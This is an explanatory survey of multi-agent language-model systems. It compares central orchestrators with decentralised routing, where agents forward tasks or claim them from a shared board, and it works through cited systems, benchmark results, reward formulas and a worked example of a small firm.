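# Central orchestrators and decentralised task routing in multi-agent language-model systems

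## What central orchestration and decentralised routing are

A multi-agent language-model system is a group of AI agents that work together on one task or serve the same stream of tasks. An *agent* is a large language model that reads the task, calls a tool such as a web search or a code interpreter, reads the result, and repeats this loop until the task is done. Under central orchestration, one agent or program decides which agent does which piece of work, while under decentralised routing the agents decide this among themselves.

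Anthropic defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". At each step of the loop, an agent chooses what to do next based on the last result, so a coding agent can edit a file again if a test still fails. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes agents from workflows, which are chains of model calls in an order fixed by a programmer.

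Groups of agents can now be very large. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,000 agents that used general tools and a shared database to reproduce a formal, computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of agents had produced the first such proof two months earlier.

### Why split the work at all

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and a long task fills it up. *Subagents in the SDK*, part of Anthropic's developer documentation, gives this as one of three reasons to hand work to a second agent, which can read bulky material in its own window and keep the main agent's window free. The other two are that several agents can work at the same time, and that each can have specialised instructions that would clutter a general agent's prompt.

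*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) uses Amdahl's law, a rule from parallel computing, to calculate the most that adding agents can speed up a task. If a fraction p of the work can run in parallel and the rest must run in sequence, n agents can finish at most 1/((1 − p) + p/n) times as fast as one. However many agents join, the limit is 20 times as fast when p is 95% and twice as fast when p is 50%. The formula doesn't include the time agents spend communicating, which reduces the speedup further.

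Splitting work among agents also loses information. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a single agent keeps its whole history in one place, whereas a team has to compress that history into messages. In October 2026, Anthropic published advice on merging helper agents back into the main one, saying that having fewer helpers can improve quality while reducing cost and delay. For each task, a builder therefore has to justify using a team.

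### An example: five agents and a mixed stream of tasks

A small firm might run five agents. A coding agent writes and repairs programs. A testing agent writes tests and reviews code. A research agent searches the web and reads documents, and a mathematics agent has a calculator and a proof checker. A general agent can do all of this, but less well than the specialists.

Tasks arrive at uneven intervals throughout the day. Most need only one kind of work, such as repairing a broken login page, researching a supplier, or proving an inequality. Occasionally one needs several kinds, such as "find the best published method for planning our delivery routes, program it, and prove how long it can take to run".

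The firm is invented, but systems like it exist. *DEALS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents one in which three to seven agents answer a stream of questions of different types. Those agents differ in their underlying models rather than their tools, and their skill at each type of task is measured by the share they have got right. The firm's agents could differ in either way, as long as the choice of agent affects the result.

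### Three separate questions

The delivery-route task raises the questions of who splits it into parts, who decides which agent gets each part, and who checks and combines the finished parts.

An *orchestrator* is the one agent or program that does all of this, and a *worker* is an agent that carries out a part an orchestrator assigns to it. Descriptions of central systems usually describe these jobs together. *InconLens* (2026) describes an orchestrator that breaks up the request, assigns the subtasks, monitors progress and decides whether to go on, change strategy or stop. *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination* (Peng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) likewise puts planning, assignment, review and the merging of results in one controller.

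A *router* is the component that chooses which agent or model receives a task, and it may do nothing else. *Uno-Orchestra* (2026) distinguishes a plain model router from an orchestrator that also splits the task. A router can be as simple as a rule table that sends every mathematics question to agent A, an example given in *ORCH* (2026). *ORCH* also describes routers that choose partly at random, to try out agents other than the current favourite. Routing can also be spread across the agents, as in DEALS, where each agent has its own router.

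Five designs from 2026 show how much the answers can differ. Anthropic's developer guide *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) describes two of them: the orchestrator–subagent pattern, which the coding tool Claude Code uses, and "agent teams", whose workers keep running through many assignments. In the third, Anthropic's security researchers gave 45 agents the same prompt and asked them to find vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects. The fourth is DeLM, a system for long programming tasks presented in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context* (Mao, Gu and colleagues, 2026), and the fifth is DEALS.

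| Design | Who splits the task | Who assigns the parts | Who checks and combines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator–subagent | Orchestrator | Orchestrator | Orchestrator |
| Agent teams | Coordinator | Workers claim from a shared queue | Coordinator |
| Vulnerability search | Agents, on a shared forum | Agents, on the same forum | Agents review each other; one arbiter agent decides |
| DeLM | The first agent to start, then any agent | Agents claim from a shared queue | Each agent, for its own complete solution |
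| DEALS | Whichever agent is working on the task | The router inside each agent | The agent that finishes the task |

Only the first design is central throughout. The vulnerability search is close to the opposite because the agents organised all the work themselves, but a single arbiter still decided whether each finding was valid and new. A builder can therefore let agents organise their own work and still keep a central check on quality.

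Agent teams are harder to classify as central or decentralised. Anthropic's guide describes workers that claim tasks from a queue, and a few lines later a coordinator that assigns tasks to them. Either arrangement can work, but someone building the system has to pick one.

Central orchestration and decentralised routing differ in who assigns tasks. Routing is decentralised when the agents themselves decide who takes a task and no agent is in charge of all assignments. An agent team whose workers claim their own tasks from a queue therefore has decentralised routing, even if a coordinator starts the workers and tests their output.

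### Topologies and the number of channels

A *topology* is the pattern of which agents can send messages to which. Kim and colleagues distinguish four for teams:

- **Independent.** The agents work without any contact and send their outputs to a final merging step.
- **Star.** An orchestrator exchanges messages with each worker, and the workers do not talk to each other.
- **All-to-all.** Every agent can message every other agent.
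- **Hybrid.** A star with some direct links between workers added.

A star with n workers has n channels, one per worker. In an all-to-all group of n agents, each agent can pair with n − 1 others, so counting each pair once gives n(n − 1)/2 channels. A hybrid falls in between, with n channels plus any direct links the builder adds.

| Agents (n) | Channels in a star | Channels, all-to-all |
|---|---|---|
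| 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | 45 |
| 100 | 100 | 4,950 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 499,500 |

The difference hardly matters for the firm with five agents, but with a thousand agents it rules out having every agent communicate with every other. Messages can outnumber channels. Mao and colleagues count n(n − 1) messages for each round of a discussion in which all agents read all the others, or 20 messages for five agents, because every channel carries one message each way.

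The totals do not show how the reading is divided among agents. In a star with n workers, the orchestrator has n channels to attend to and each worker has one. In an all-to-all group of n agents, each has n − 1, so full discussion gives every agent about as many channels as the orchestrator has in a star. These counts are upper limits on the reading, because an agent may use few of its channels and the messages may be tiny. In the DEALS experiments, every agent could reach every other, but the routers needed only numbers from their neighbours describing how busy each was and how often it succeeded.

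A system's topology doesn't show which component makes the decisions. Suppose the firm's agents never message each other but read and write a *shared task board*, a common list where they post, claim and report work. The diagram is a star with five channels, but the centre is a database that assigns nothing. Anthropic's guide calls this shared state and treats it as the only one of its five patterns in which no intermediary manages the flow of information. The guide also describes a message bus, in which agents subscribe to topics and a central router delivers matching messages. This is also a star, and its router decides where messages go but does no planning or checking.

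### What researchers mean by "decentralised"

The word covers at least three mechanisms.

In Kim and colleagues' study of five architectures, the agents in decentralised teams debate over several rounds, with every agent communicating with all the others, until they agree on an answer. They don't use the rounds to decide who does which part of the work.

Mieczkowski and colleagues use "decentralised" to describe agents that choose their own subtasks. They gave teams of up to five agents a programming job already divided into twenty subtasks, and in the decentralised condition the agents had to agree by message who would do which. Agents in DeLM also choose their own subtasks, but they write the list of subtasks too.

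In DEALS, agents route a stream of separate tasks, many of which are in progress at once. Each task arrives at an agent, which either works on it or passes it to a neighbour. The earlier system AgentNet is similar, but the language model itself chooses whether to execute, split or forward each task.

These mechanisms fail in different ways. Debaters spend their effort reading one another's output. Agents that pick their own subtasks get in each other's way, and Mieczkowski and colleagues saw them overwrite each other's files and start subtasks before the groundwork was done. When tasks arrive in a stream, one may go to an agent that is too busy or not good enough. A finding that debate wastes computation is therefore very weak evidence about whether the firm's coding agent should be allowed to hand a task to the general agent. Only the second and third mechanisms are decentralised routing.

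Some papers use "decentralized" even more loosely. *Symphony-Coord* (2026) favours "decentralized execution", in which the workers run independently but a lightweight router still dispatches each task, so assignment is central. *Iterative Critique-and-Routing Controller for Multi-Agent Systems with Heterogeneous LLMs* (2026) classes teams as "decentralized" if their agents have set roles and interact through predefined workflows. In these teams, the developer settles the assignment before the system runs.

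### What researchers mean by "central"

"Central" is also ambiguous. The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) describes an orchestrator that stays active during execution, receiving results, working out the next actions and sending new instructions. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026) describes a planner that writes the whole plan before execution starts, usually as a graph whose nodes are subtasks and whose arrows show what must come before what. Planning is just as central in the second design, but far less of it can respond to events.

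The teams that Mieczkowski and colleagues call "centralised" had no active leader during the task. Each agent started with a preassigned share of the twenty subtasks. This is close to the predefined workflows that *Iterative Critique-and-Routing Controller* counts as decentralised, so two papers can give opposite labels to nearly the same arrangement.

Mieczkowski and colleagues found that the preassigned teams suffered more from *stragglers*, slow agents that hold up the others. They attribute this to the fixed assignments, which prevented quicker agents from taking over a slow agent's work. This is good evidence against fixing assignments in advance, but much weaker evidence against a live orchestrator, which could in principle notice the delay and move the work.

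Suppose twelve coding tasks arrive at the firm within a few minutes. If a rule table sends all coding to the coding agent, that agent's *backlog*, the tasks it has waiting or in progress, grows to twelve while the general agent sits idle. A live orchestrator can divert some of them if it tracks how busy each agent is and is not itself overloaded by the arrivals. With decentralised routing, the coding agent passes tasks on itself, or the general agent claims them from the board, and neither needs information about what the other three agents are doing.

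## Setting up a central orchestrator

A central orchestrator assigns the parts of a request, checks the results, and repeats these steps until it can combine the results or has to stop.

Suppose the firm adds an orchestrator to its five agents and gives it the delivery-route task. The builder must make a choice at almost every step.

### A program or a language model in charge

The orchestrator can be an ordinary program. In *ORCH*, which handles multiple-choice questions, fixed rules split each question, assign the agents and merge their answers. These rules make the system's behaviour easier to reproduce and debug, and they work because every multiple-choice question has the same format. ORCH can also favour agents with a good recent record, but updating the record requires the correct answers, which a live system usually doesn't have.

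A program could also handle most of the firm's tasks, since a simple rule can send a broken login page to the coding agent. The delivery-route task is harder to program for because the coding and mathematics agents' work depends on what the research agent finds. A language model can read those findings and use them to write the next instructions.

A language model and a program can also share the job. In *PROGROUTER* (Li, Abdelmoniem and Wang, 2026), a language model decides which role should act next, such as analyst or coder, and a separate algorithm chooses the model that fills the role. The firm could similarly let a language model write the plan while a program enforces the order of the parts, the spending limit and the number of retries. The limits then hold even when the language model makes a mistake.

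### Splitting the request

A reasonable plan for the delivery-route task has four parts:

| Part | Waits for | Worker | Accepted when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a method | Nothing | Research agent | The report names one method, its source and its assumptions |
| Write the program | Method | Coding agent | The program plans last month's deliveries |
| Prove the running time | Method | Mathematics agent | The proof checker accepts the proof |
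| Test the program | Program | Testing agent | All tests pass |

Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* recommends dividing work by the information each part needs, and warns against dividing it by type of work. An agent that writes a feature should also write its tests, because it already has the context. In one of Anthropic's experiments, agents specialised as planner, implementer, tester and reviewer spent more tokens on coordination than on the work itself.

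By that standard, the firm's division between a coding agent and a testing agent is questionable. The coding agent should probably write the ordinary tests as it goes. The testing agent is still useful for checking the finished program from outside, because it can do that with the requirements, the program and very little of their history.

Many requests don't need to be split between agents. An orchestrator that splits the login repair into "diagnose", "fix" and "review" makes three agents read the same files. In Anthropic's tests, multi-agent systems typically used 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent on equivalent tasks. Anthropic also saw teams spend months on elaborate designs before finding that a better prompt for one agent worked equally well.

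### Choosing a worker and a model

Specialist agents help when a general agent has too many tools. According to Anthropic, an agent with more than roughly 20 tools often struggles to pick the right one. A search function that loads tool descriptions only when the agent needs them can ease the problem without a second agent. Anthropic's version cuts token use by up to 85%.

With specialists, the orchestrator has to pick the right agent instead, and it can pick wrongly. For example, it might assign "Prove how long it can take to run" to the testing agent, which would time the program on some sample routes and report the longest time. That measurement wouldn't give the firm the worst-case guarantee it had asked for, because other routes could take longer.

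The choice of model also matters, because the model that uses the least energy per call can use more energy per task. Li and colleagues ran 164 programming tasks from the HumanEval Plus benchmark with one model in every worker role. The smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, solved 19.1% of the tasks and used an average of 5,952 joules. A 35-billion-parameter model solved 97.1% and used 5,443 joules. The small model failed so often that its repeated attempts used more energy than it saved by using less per call.

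### Writing the instructions

A worker starts with a clean context window, so it lacks the information in the orchestrator's context. If the orchestrator tells a research agent only to "research delivery routing", the agent may return a survey of the whole field when the coding agent needs one method. A better instruction includes the number of vans and stops, a request for a single method with its source and assumptions, and a note that another agent will write the program.

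That last detail prevents duplicated work. Without it, the research agent may write its own program, and the coding agent may search for a method even though the research agent has already chosen one. The firm then pays for the same work twice and could end up with a program for one method and a proof about another.

Checkers need equally precise instructions. Anthropic reports that their most significant failure is passing work after running only one or two tests. It advises writing "Run the full test suite and report all failures" instead of "make sure it works", and telling the checker to try inputs that should fail. The testing agent could try an address that doesn't exist, or more parcels than the vans can hold.

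### Running workers in turn or in parallel

Suppose that choosing the method takes 20 minutes, programming 40, testing 10 and the proof 30. Done one after another, the four parts take 100 minutes. If the mathematics agent works on the proof while the other two agents program and test, the task takes 20 + 50 = 70 minutes. Anthropic warns that subagents run one after another unless the builder explicitly makes them parallel, and that a team run in sequence costs more and saves no time.

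Working in turn has the advantage that each instruction can use all the earlier results. If the coding agent finds after half an hour that the method is unsuitable, a proof started at the same time is wasted. Parallel work is safest for parts that don't affect each other, such as reading about three unrelated families of routing methods.

### Returning short reports or full transcripts

A worker can return everything it read and did, or only a summary. According to Agentic AI's *Anthropic Context Engineering*, a set of notes on Anthropic's guidance, a worker may use tens of thousands of tokens and typically returns a summary of 1,000 to 2,000. If each of the four parts used 50,000 tokens, full transcripts would add 200,000 tokens to the orchestrator's context, compared with 8,000 for summaries of 2,000 tokens each.

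Short reports can omit something that another worker needs. For example, the published running time might hold only if each van makes at most 20 stops, and the research agent might leave this out. The mathematics agent would then have no reason to check how many stops the firm's vans make. As Anthropic notes, the orchestrator has to recognise when one worker's finding affects another's work.

A sensible compromise is to return a short report to the orchestrator and save the full material in a file, so the mathematics agent can still open the original paper.

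### Keeping track of progress

For a short task, the orchestrator can keep the plan and the results in its own context window, which takes no extra work. On a long task the window fills up, and a crash can erase the only record of what the workers have finished.

The alternative is a *ledger*, a written record of the goal, the plan, the results so far and any open problems. The coordinator in Li and colleagues' system keeps a ledger, uses it to spot failures, and reassigns subtasks when the plan isn't working. Ordinary programs can also read a ledger, and one in their system uses it to calculate how close the task is to completion.

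The firm could make a ledger by adding a status column to the table above. Each entry should include the evidence for its status. If the coding agent reports success and the orchestrator marks the task "done" without a test result, later decisions that depend on that task will rely on an unchecked claim.

### Accepting work, replanning and stopping

If the testing agent reports that the program takes six hours to plan 200 stops, the orchestrator sends the program back to the coding agent with the failing case. Anthropic's sample code does the same. It adds the checker's list of problems to the original requirements and stops with an error after three failed attempts.

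On the second attempt, the coding agent adds a shortcut that discards unpromising routes early, and the program passes every test. By now the mathematics agent has finished a correct proof, but it covers the published method, which has no shortcut. The orchestrator has to notice this, reopen the proof and send the mathematics agent the new version. If it only checked that all four parts were finished, the firm would receive a working program with a valid proof of a different method.

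The combined result therefore needs its own check, in this case that the program and the proof are about the same method. A capable orchestrator can do this check itself. Anthropic found that orchestrators running on models like Claude Opus 4.5 could increasingly judge their workers' results without a separate checker. A separate checker is still useful when the orchestrator is weaker or the check needs special tools.

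The loop also needs a rule for stopping when the checks keep failing. Anthropic recommends setting a maximum number of rounds, after which the system passes the task to a person or returns its best attempt with caveats. A tested program with a note that the proof is missing would still be useful to the firm.

### A deployed case: Anthropic's research system

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes the orchestrator behind Claude's research feature. A lead agent plans the search, starts three to five subagents in parallel and combines their findings. A separate pass then adds the citations.

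A team with Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents scored 90.2% higher than Claude Opus 4 alone on Anthropic's internal research test. One question asked for all board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team divided up the search and found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly, one query at a time, and did not find them.

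The team also used far more computation. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's multi-agent system overview a must read for CIOs* reports that single agents use about 4 times as many tokens as a chat. The AI Engineer's *How Anthropic Built Multi-Agent Deep Research* reports that multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many as a chat, or nearly 4 times as many as a single agent. In Anthropic's analysis of BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web searches, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance.

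Anthropic attributes the success of multi-agent systems mainly to their using enough tokens on the problem. The 90.2% figure is therefore good evidence that the team of agents did better, but weak evidence that dividing the work was the reason. Comparing the team with a single agent that uses the same number of tokens would separate the effect of dividing the work from the effect of using more tokens. Even so, extra context windows may be a practical way to use more tokens, because a single agent's window fills up.

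The AI Engineer also reports a 90% cut in research time on complex queries, while Anthropic's later guidance is that multi-agent systems often take longer overall than single agents. Both can be true if the multi-agent systems also do more work. Running subagents in parallel is faster than running the same subagents in turn, but a single agent may finish sooner because it reads much less. Anthropic now presents thoroughness as the main benefit of parallel agents.

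The 2025 article described most coding tasks as a poor fit for this design because they have fewer independent parts than research does. Anthropic has since become more cautious about recommending teams of agents at all. For builders who do need one, it still recommends starting with an orchestrator and subagents in most cases.

### Training an orchestrator to split only when it pays

Anthropic's lead agent is a general model following a prompt. Researchers have also trained models specifically to orchestrate, partly because models without that training can do it badly. *Decoupled Multi-Agent Orchestration* (Wu and Lu, 2026) tested two planners that had not been trained to orchestrate, with 8 billion and 27 billion parameters, each directing a pool of six small models. They averaged 38.3% and 36.6% over eight benchmarks. The best single worker scored 39.2% with one call per task, while the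 planners' teams made nearly five. Larger models might plan better, but the result shows that splitting a task can make the answer worse and more expensive.

In *LLMRouter*, Feng, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared more than 16 routers. Some send each question to one model, while others split it over several rounds. The extra rounds often added cost and redundant information without a consistent gain. Whether they helped depended on how capable the model that split the question was.

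*Uno-Orchestra* trains one model with 7 billion parameters to decide whether to split a task and to choose a worker model and an action for each subtask, such as running code or retrieving a document. The trained model can also answer without calling any worker. The nine workers are commercial models whose prices per token differ by more than a hundredfold.

Training has two stages. The model first learns to imitate 61,201 successful solutions by a stronger orchestrator, on tasks that it couldn't previously solve. It then practises on 2,976 questions that the stronger orchestrator had also failed, and receives a reward after each attempt:

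reward = b(1 − 0.1c) + (1 − b)s

Here b is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, c is the cost on a scale from 0 to 1, and s is a bonus of at most 0.1 for a properly formatted plan. A correct answer earns between 0.9 and 1, depending on cost, and a wrong one earns at most 0.1, so the model can't gain by giving low-cost wrong answers. The training method also passes part of the reward back to each turn, so a good early choice gets some credit.

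The researchers hid the workers' names during training and shuffled their labels for every task. An earlier version without this precaution was less than one percentage point more accurate in each subject area, but its average cost per question was $0.82 instead of $0.16. The model had learned to rely on the names instead of on how well each worker performed.

The full system averaged 77.0% over 13 benchmarks at $0.10 per question. AgentOrchestra, the strongest competing system that used a planner and workers, averaged about 66% at $1.21. Before training, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 48.1% with the same workers, so most of the improvement came from better decisions about how to use them.

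Uno-Orchestra was much more accurate than AgentOrchestra on problems from the AIME mathematics competition, solving 66.5% against 31.2%. AgentOrchestra was ahead by about one percentage point on GAIA, which tests general assistance with tools, and on SWE-bench, which tests repairs to real software. The firm's larger tasks resemble those two benchmarks more than they resemble AIME, so it should mainly expect lower costs.

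### Training for workers that will change

An orchestrator that learns which worker suits which task may need retraining when the firm replaces a model. Wu and Lu's system, DeOrch, avoids this by separating the planner from the component that chooses workers.

The planner, an 8-billion-parameter model, first splits the task into subtasks without any information about the workers. For each subtask, a second component, the matcher, gives the planner six numbers that describe how well the available workers can handle it, including the estimated success rate of the best worker and how much the others could add. The planner uses these numbers to choose between a single worker and a group that votes, debates or reviews. The matcher then picks the workers.

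The matcher estimates a worker's skill from a fixed set of test tasks that every worker has attempted once. For a new subtask, it averages the worker's results on these tests, giving more weight to the tests most similar to the subtask. Adding a new worker only requires running it on the tests.

A task could fail because of how it was split or how the workers collaborated. To tell these causes apart, Wu and Lu generate several splits for each training task and try several collaboration plans with each. Suppose three of four plans succeed with split A and one of four with split B. The success rates are 0.75 and 0.25, with an average of 0.5, so A gets a credit of +0.25 and B gets −0.25. The system compares each collaboration plan only with others that used the same split. It also reduces a successful plan's reward for each worker call the plan makes.

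Wu and Lu then replaced all the workers with four models the planner had never used, without any retraining:

| Design | Average score, original workers | Calls per task, original workers | Average score, new workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single worker | 39.2% | 1.00 | 40.8% |
| All workers answer independently | 46.0% | 7.00 | 47.5% |
| Conductor | 44.0% | 6.16 | 40.9% |
| DeOrch | 51.5% | 5.35 | 50.2% |

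Conductor, another trained orchestrator, learns task splitting and worker assignment jointly. With the new workers, it barely beat the best of them working alone. DeOrch kept most of its lead, which is good evidence for separating the two decisions.

The matcher did less well on new types of task. When Wu and Lu left the relevant type out of the test set, it chose a successful worker 75.45% of the time, compared with 75.26% for always using the strongest worker. Perfect choices would have reached 87.17%. A firm that uses this method therefore needs test tasks that resemble its own work.

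Most of DeOrch's benefit came from splitting tasks into subtasks. With one worker per subtask and no voting, debate or review, the system still averaged 50.4% and made only 1.68 calls per task. Adding these steps raised the average by 1.1 percentage points but more than tripled the number of calls, so many builders would do better without them.

### Choosing models as the task progresses

Uno-Orchestra and DeOrch do most of their learning before deployment, whereas ProgRouter, by Li and colleagues, learns while it runs. Its language-model coordinator chooses the next role, and its trained component chooses a model for that role at each step.

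ProgRouter first gives the task a progress score g between 0 and 1. It starts from a broad category (invalid, recoverable, partly successful or complete) and adjusts for the share of requirements met, the recent trend, and how much the last step changed. It then predicts the progress y that each available model would add, and values it at V(1 − g)y, where V sets the importance of quality relative to time and energy use. Finally, it subtracts penalties for time and energy, which grow as the task uses up its budget or when earlier tasks have gone over budget.

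Suppose a large model is predicted to add 0.3 to g and a small one 0.1. The large model's advantage is worth 0.8 × 0.2 × V = 0.16V when g is 0.2, but only 0.08V when g is 0.6, so ProgRouter is less likely to choose the large model at the higher value. After each step, it compares the predicted change in g with the actual change. It also sometimes picks a model at random, less often as it collects more data, to learn about models it would otherwise not use.

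The training signal is the system's own estimate of progress. If the scoring rules count a finished but wrong program as progress, the router will learn to send more tasks to models that produce such programs. Developers also have to write new rules for each kind of task.

Li and colleagues tested ProgRouter against three other routing methods on four benchmarks, with an energy limit for each. ProgRouter scored higher than the other methods on three of the benchmarks. On the fourth, a set of mathematics problems, it scored 84.3% against 87.8% for a method called Cascadia, but used 11% less energy.

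ProgRouter compares less favourably with a single strong model. On MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, ProgRouter solved 79.4%, while the 35-billion-parameter model alone solved 93.9% and exceeded the energy limit by only 7%. That model is the better choice for a builder who can use slightly more energy. Routing was more valuable in mathematics, where the strongest model solved 92.2% but used more than four times as much energy as ProgRouter.

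### Training an orchestrator to work in parallel

The Chinese company Moonshot AI trained the orchestrator of its Kimi K2.5 model to create subagents and give them parallel tasks. The Prompt Engineering Guide describes a reward with three parts. The first is for running subagents in parallel, because the orchestrator otherwise tends to do everything in sequence. The second is for subagents finishing their tasks, which discourages the orchestrator from creating many subagents with no real work to do. The third is for the quality of the final answer.

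Training measures how long a task takes in *critical steps*, the number of steps in the longest chain that must happen one after another. If the orchestrator takes 3 steps and then starts two subagents that need 10 and 20, the task takes 3 + 20 = 23 critical steps, although the agents take 33 steps in total. Moonshot AI's *K2.6 Agent Swarm* describes a later version that can direct up to 300 subagents. In large searches, a single agent needs 3 to 4.5 times as many critical steps as this version.

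Critical steps measure waiting time, and a swarm can reduce them while using many more tokens. Moonshot's reward encourages the orchestrator to create subagents, which the firm might want for a broad supplier search that someone is waiting for. It might prefer Uno-Orchestra's cost term, which discourages unnecessary calls, for the steady stream of small repairs.

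## Letting agents forward or claim tasks themselves

Agents can divide work without an orchestrator by passing tasks to one another or by taking them from a shared task board. When agents pass tasks on, the agent holding a task decides where it goes next. With a board, a task waits until an agent claims it.

Suppose the firm removes its orchestrator and leaves the delivery-route task to the five agents.

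### Execute, split or forward

Yang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *AgentNet*, describe a network of agents that pass tasks on. Each agent has a router and an executor, and both rely on a language model. When a task arrives, the router chooses one of three actions:

- **Execute.** The agent does the whole task itself.
- **Split.** The agent does the parts that suit it and sends the rest to other agents.
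- **Forward.** The agent passes the task on unchanged.

The delivery-route task might start at the research agent, whose router splits it. The research agent chooses a published method, then sends the programming to the coding agent and the proof to the general agent. The general agent isn't good at proofs, so it forwards that part to the mathematics agent. A poor first choice of agent therefore adds some delay but needn't spoil the result.

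An agent chooses a recipient by comparing the skills the task needs with the *capability vector* of each of the other agents, a list of numbers that rate skills such as reasoning and language. The formula doesn't include backlog, so agents would keep sending coding tasks to the coding agent however busy it was. DEALS includes backlog in its score.

An agent that splits a task passes on its results but not its reasons for the split. Yang and colleagues chose this rule to stop one agent's planning mistakes from spreading, but useful information can also be lost. For example, if the research agent made the proof a separate subtask because the method has an unusual assumption, the mathematics agent may never learn about that assumption.

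### Learning where to send tasks

AgentNet gives each link between two agents a weight. After agent i sends work to agent j, the system updates the weight w of that link:

new w = α × old w + (1 − α) × S

S measures how well the work went, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the link's history counts. In Yang and colleagues' example, every link starts with a weight of 1. The system removes links whose weight falls below a threshold.

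Suppose the research agent keeps sending proofs to the testing agent, which only times the program on a few routes. If α is 0.8 and S is 0 for each failure, the link's weight falls from 1 to 0.8, 0.64, 0.51 and then 0.41. With a threshold of 0.5, the fourth failure removes the link.

Removing the link stops the bad proofs, but also stops the research agent from sending the testing agent any tests, because the link has one weight for all types of work. An unused link produces no new results, so its weight can't recover. A builder could keep a separate weight for each type of task and occasionally retry a removed link. Yang and colleagues list better exploration of other agents as future work.

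The system updates capability vectors with the same kind of average. Each router and executor also has a limited memory of steps from earlier successful tasks. For a new task, the agent retrieves the most similar steps and adds them to its prompt. When a memory is full, the language model picks the least useful entry to delete, based on how often the agent has used each entry, how recent it is and how much it differs from the others.

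All this learning depends on knowing whether the work succeeded. The firm has a proof checker for proofs and tests for programs, but nothing comparable for a report on a supplier. If such reports are scored unreliably, a router that learns from those scores will choose agents unreliably.

### What the AgentNet experiments found

Yang and colleagues let three agents practise on a training set, then tested them on 140 mathematics problems, 100 reasoning puzzles from the BBH benchmark and 100 tasks from API-Bank, which tests the use of software functions. They compared AgentNet with five single-agent methods and four multi-agent systems. Each cell in the table below gives AgentNet's score, then the best score among those nine.

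| Model | Mathematics | BBH | API-Bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 92.9% / 92.1% | 94% / 92% | 30% / 29% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 85.0% / 85.0% | 86% / 86% | 29% / 24% |
| Qwen-turbo | 81.4% / 82.1% | 92% / 75% | 32% / 30% |

In seven of the nine comparisons, the gap is two questions or fewer. The 17-point lead on BBH with Qwen-turbo is the main exception.

Practice made a larger difference, raising GPT-4o-mini's mathematics score from 77.9% to 85.0% and its BBH score from 76% to 86%. But practice changes the links, the capability vectors and the memories together, so these gains may have little to do with routing. Synapse, a single-agent method that also puts worked examples in the prompt, came within four points of AgentNet on all three benchmarks with DeepSeek-V3 but was much further behind with Qwen-turbo.

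Yang and colleagues tested AgentNet's routers by replacing them with random choices or with one central router. They report that AgentNet beat the random versions, and that choosing actions at random did more harm than choosing recipients at random. They don't claim that AgentNet beat the central router, which is the comparison builders most need.

A later test was less favourable. *Learning Self-Orchestration in Decentralized Agent Swarms* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used AgentNet's routing for three agents that had to make an iron pickaxe in the game Minecraft. The agents earned an average reward of 20.9 with this routing, compared with 23.8 when they took turns. The uncertainty on each figure is about 4, so the test shows no benefit from the routing. Agents that bid for each turn earned 41.5, but they had trained with the bidding system, which gave it an advantage.

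### Stopping tasks from going in circles

Forwarding fails when every agent rates another as better suited to the task. For example, a testing agent might send a proof to a coding agent, which sends it to a general agent, which sends it back to the testing agent. Each step looks reasonable on its own, but no agent works on the proof.

A rule against returning a task to its sender stops two agents from passing it back and forth, but it doesn't stop this circle of three. A stronger rule attaches a list of previous holders to the task and forbids forwarding it to any of them. This allows at most four forwards among five agents but 999 among a thousand, which would take almost three hours at ten seconds each. A large network therefore also needs a *hop limit*, a maximum number of forwards.

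AgentNet's published pseudocode keeps a list of the agents a task has visited, but uses it only to stop when the task returns to one of them. Suppose the mathematics agent is the best match for a proof and the general agent is second best. If the mathematics agent receives the proof first and forwards it to the general agent, and the general agent also forwards it, the formula selects the best match other than the general agent, which is the mathematics agent again. Because the mathematics agent is already on the list, the program stops without an answer.

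Under these rules, a task forwarded twice in a row goes unfinished. But in an example run from Yang and colleagues, a question passes through three agents before a fourth splits it, so their software must choose recipients differently. Peng and colleagues, who use AgentNet as one end of a mixed design, describe a router that also considers link weights and past experience. A builder working from the pseudocode should exclude all previous holders before choosing a recipient. When no candidates or hops remain, the current holder should attempt the task or pass it to a person.

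Splitting a task can bypass both the list and the hop limit. If the general agent splits the proof into two parts and each part starts with an empty list, both parts can be sent to the same agents again. Dividing the remaining hops between the parts prevents this. If the proof has four hops left, each part could get two, which keeps the total at four.

The agent that splits a task should record which parts it sent out. It can then tell when all the results have come back, follow up on any that are missing and combine them.

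### Claiming work from a shared board

In DeLM, Mao and colleagues replace the orchestrator with a queue and a log that every agent can read. The queue lists each task, its owner and whether it is open, claimed or done. The log contains the agents' findings, including failed approaches. Agents can add entries to the log but can't change old ones, so an agent that finds a mistake has to post a correction. They can also attach files for others to copy.

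With this design, the research agent might start first, keep the choice of method for itself, and post the program and the proof as open tasks. The coding agent claims the program and the mathematics agent claims the proof. Choosing the method takes 20 minutes, but the research agent may have a likely candidate after 12. If it posts that candidate then, the coding agent can begin eight minutes earlier.

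Later, the coding agent adds a shortcut to the program and posts the new version. DeLM instructs agents to read the board before they submit anything, so the mathematics agent should notice that its proof now covers the wrong method. Under central orchestration, the orchestrator had to notice this.

In DeLM, the first agent to claim a task gets it, and each agent can hold only one unfinished claim, so a fast agent can't reserve all the work. The software has to check that a task is open and record its new owner in a single operation, known as a lock. Otherwise two agents could see the same task as open and both start on it.

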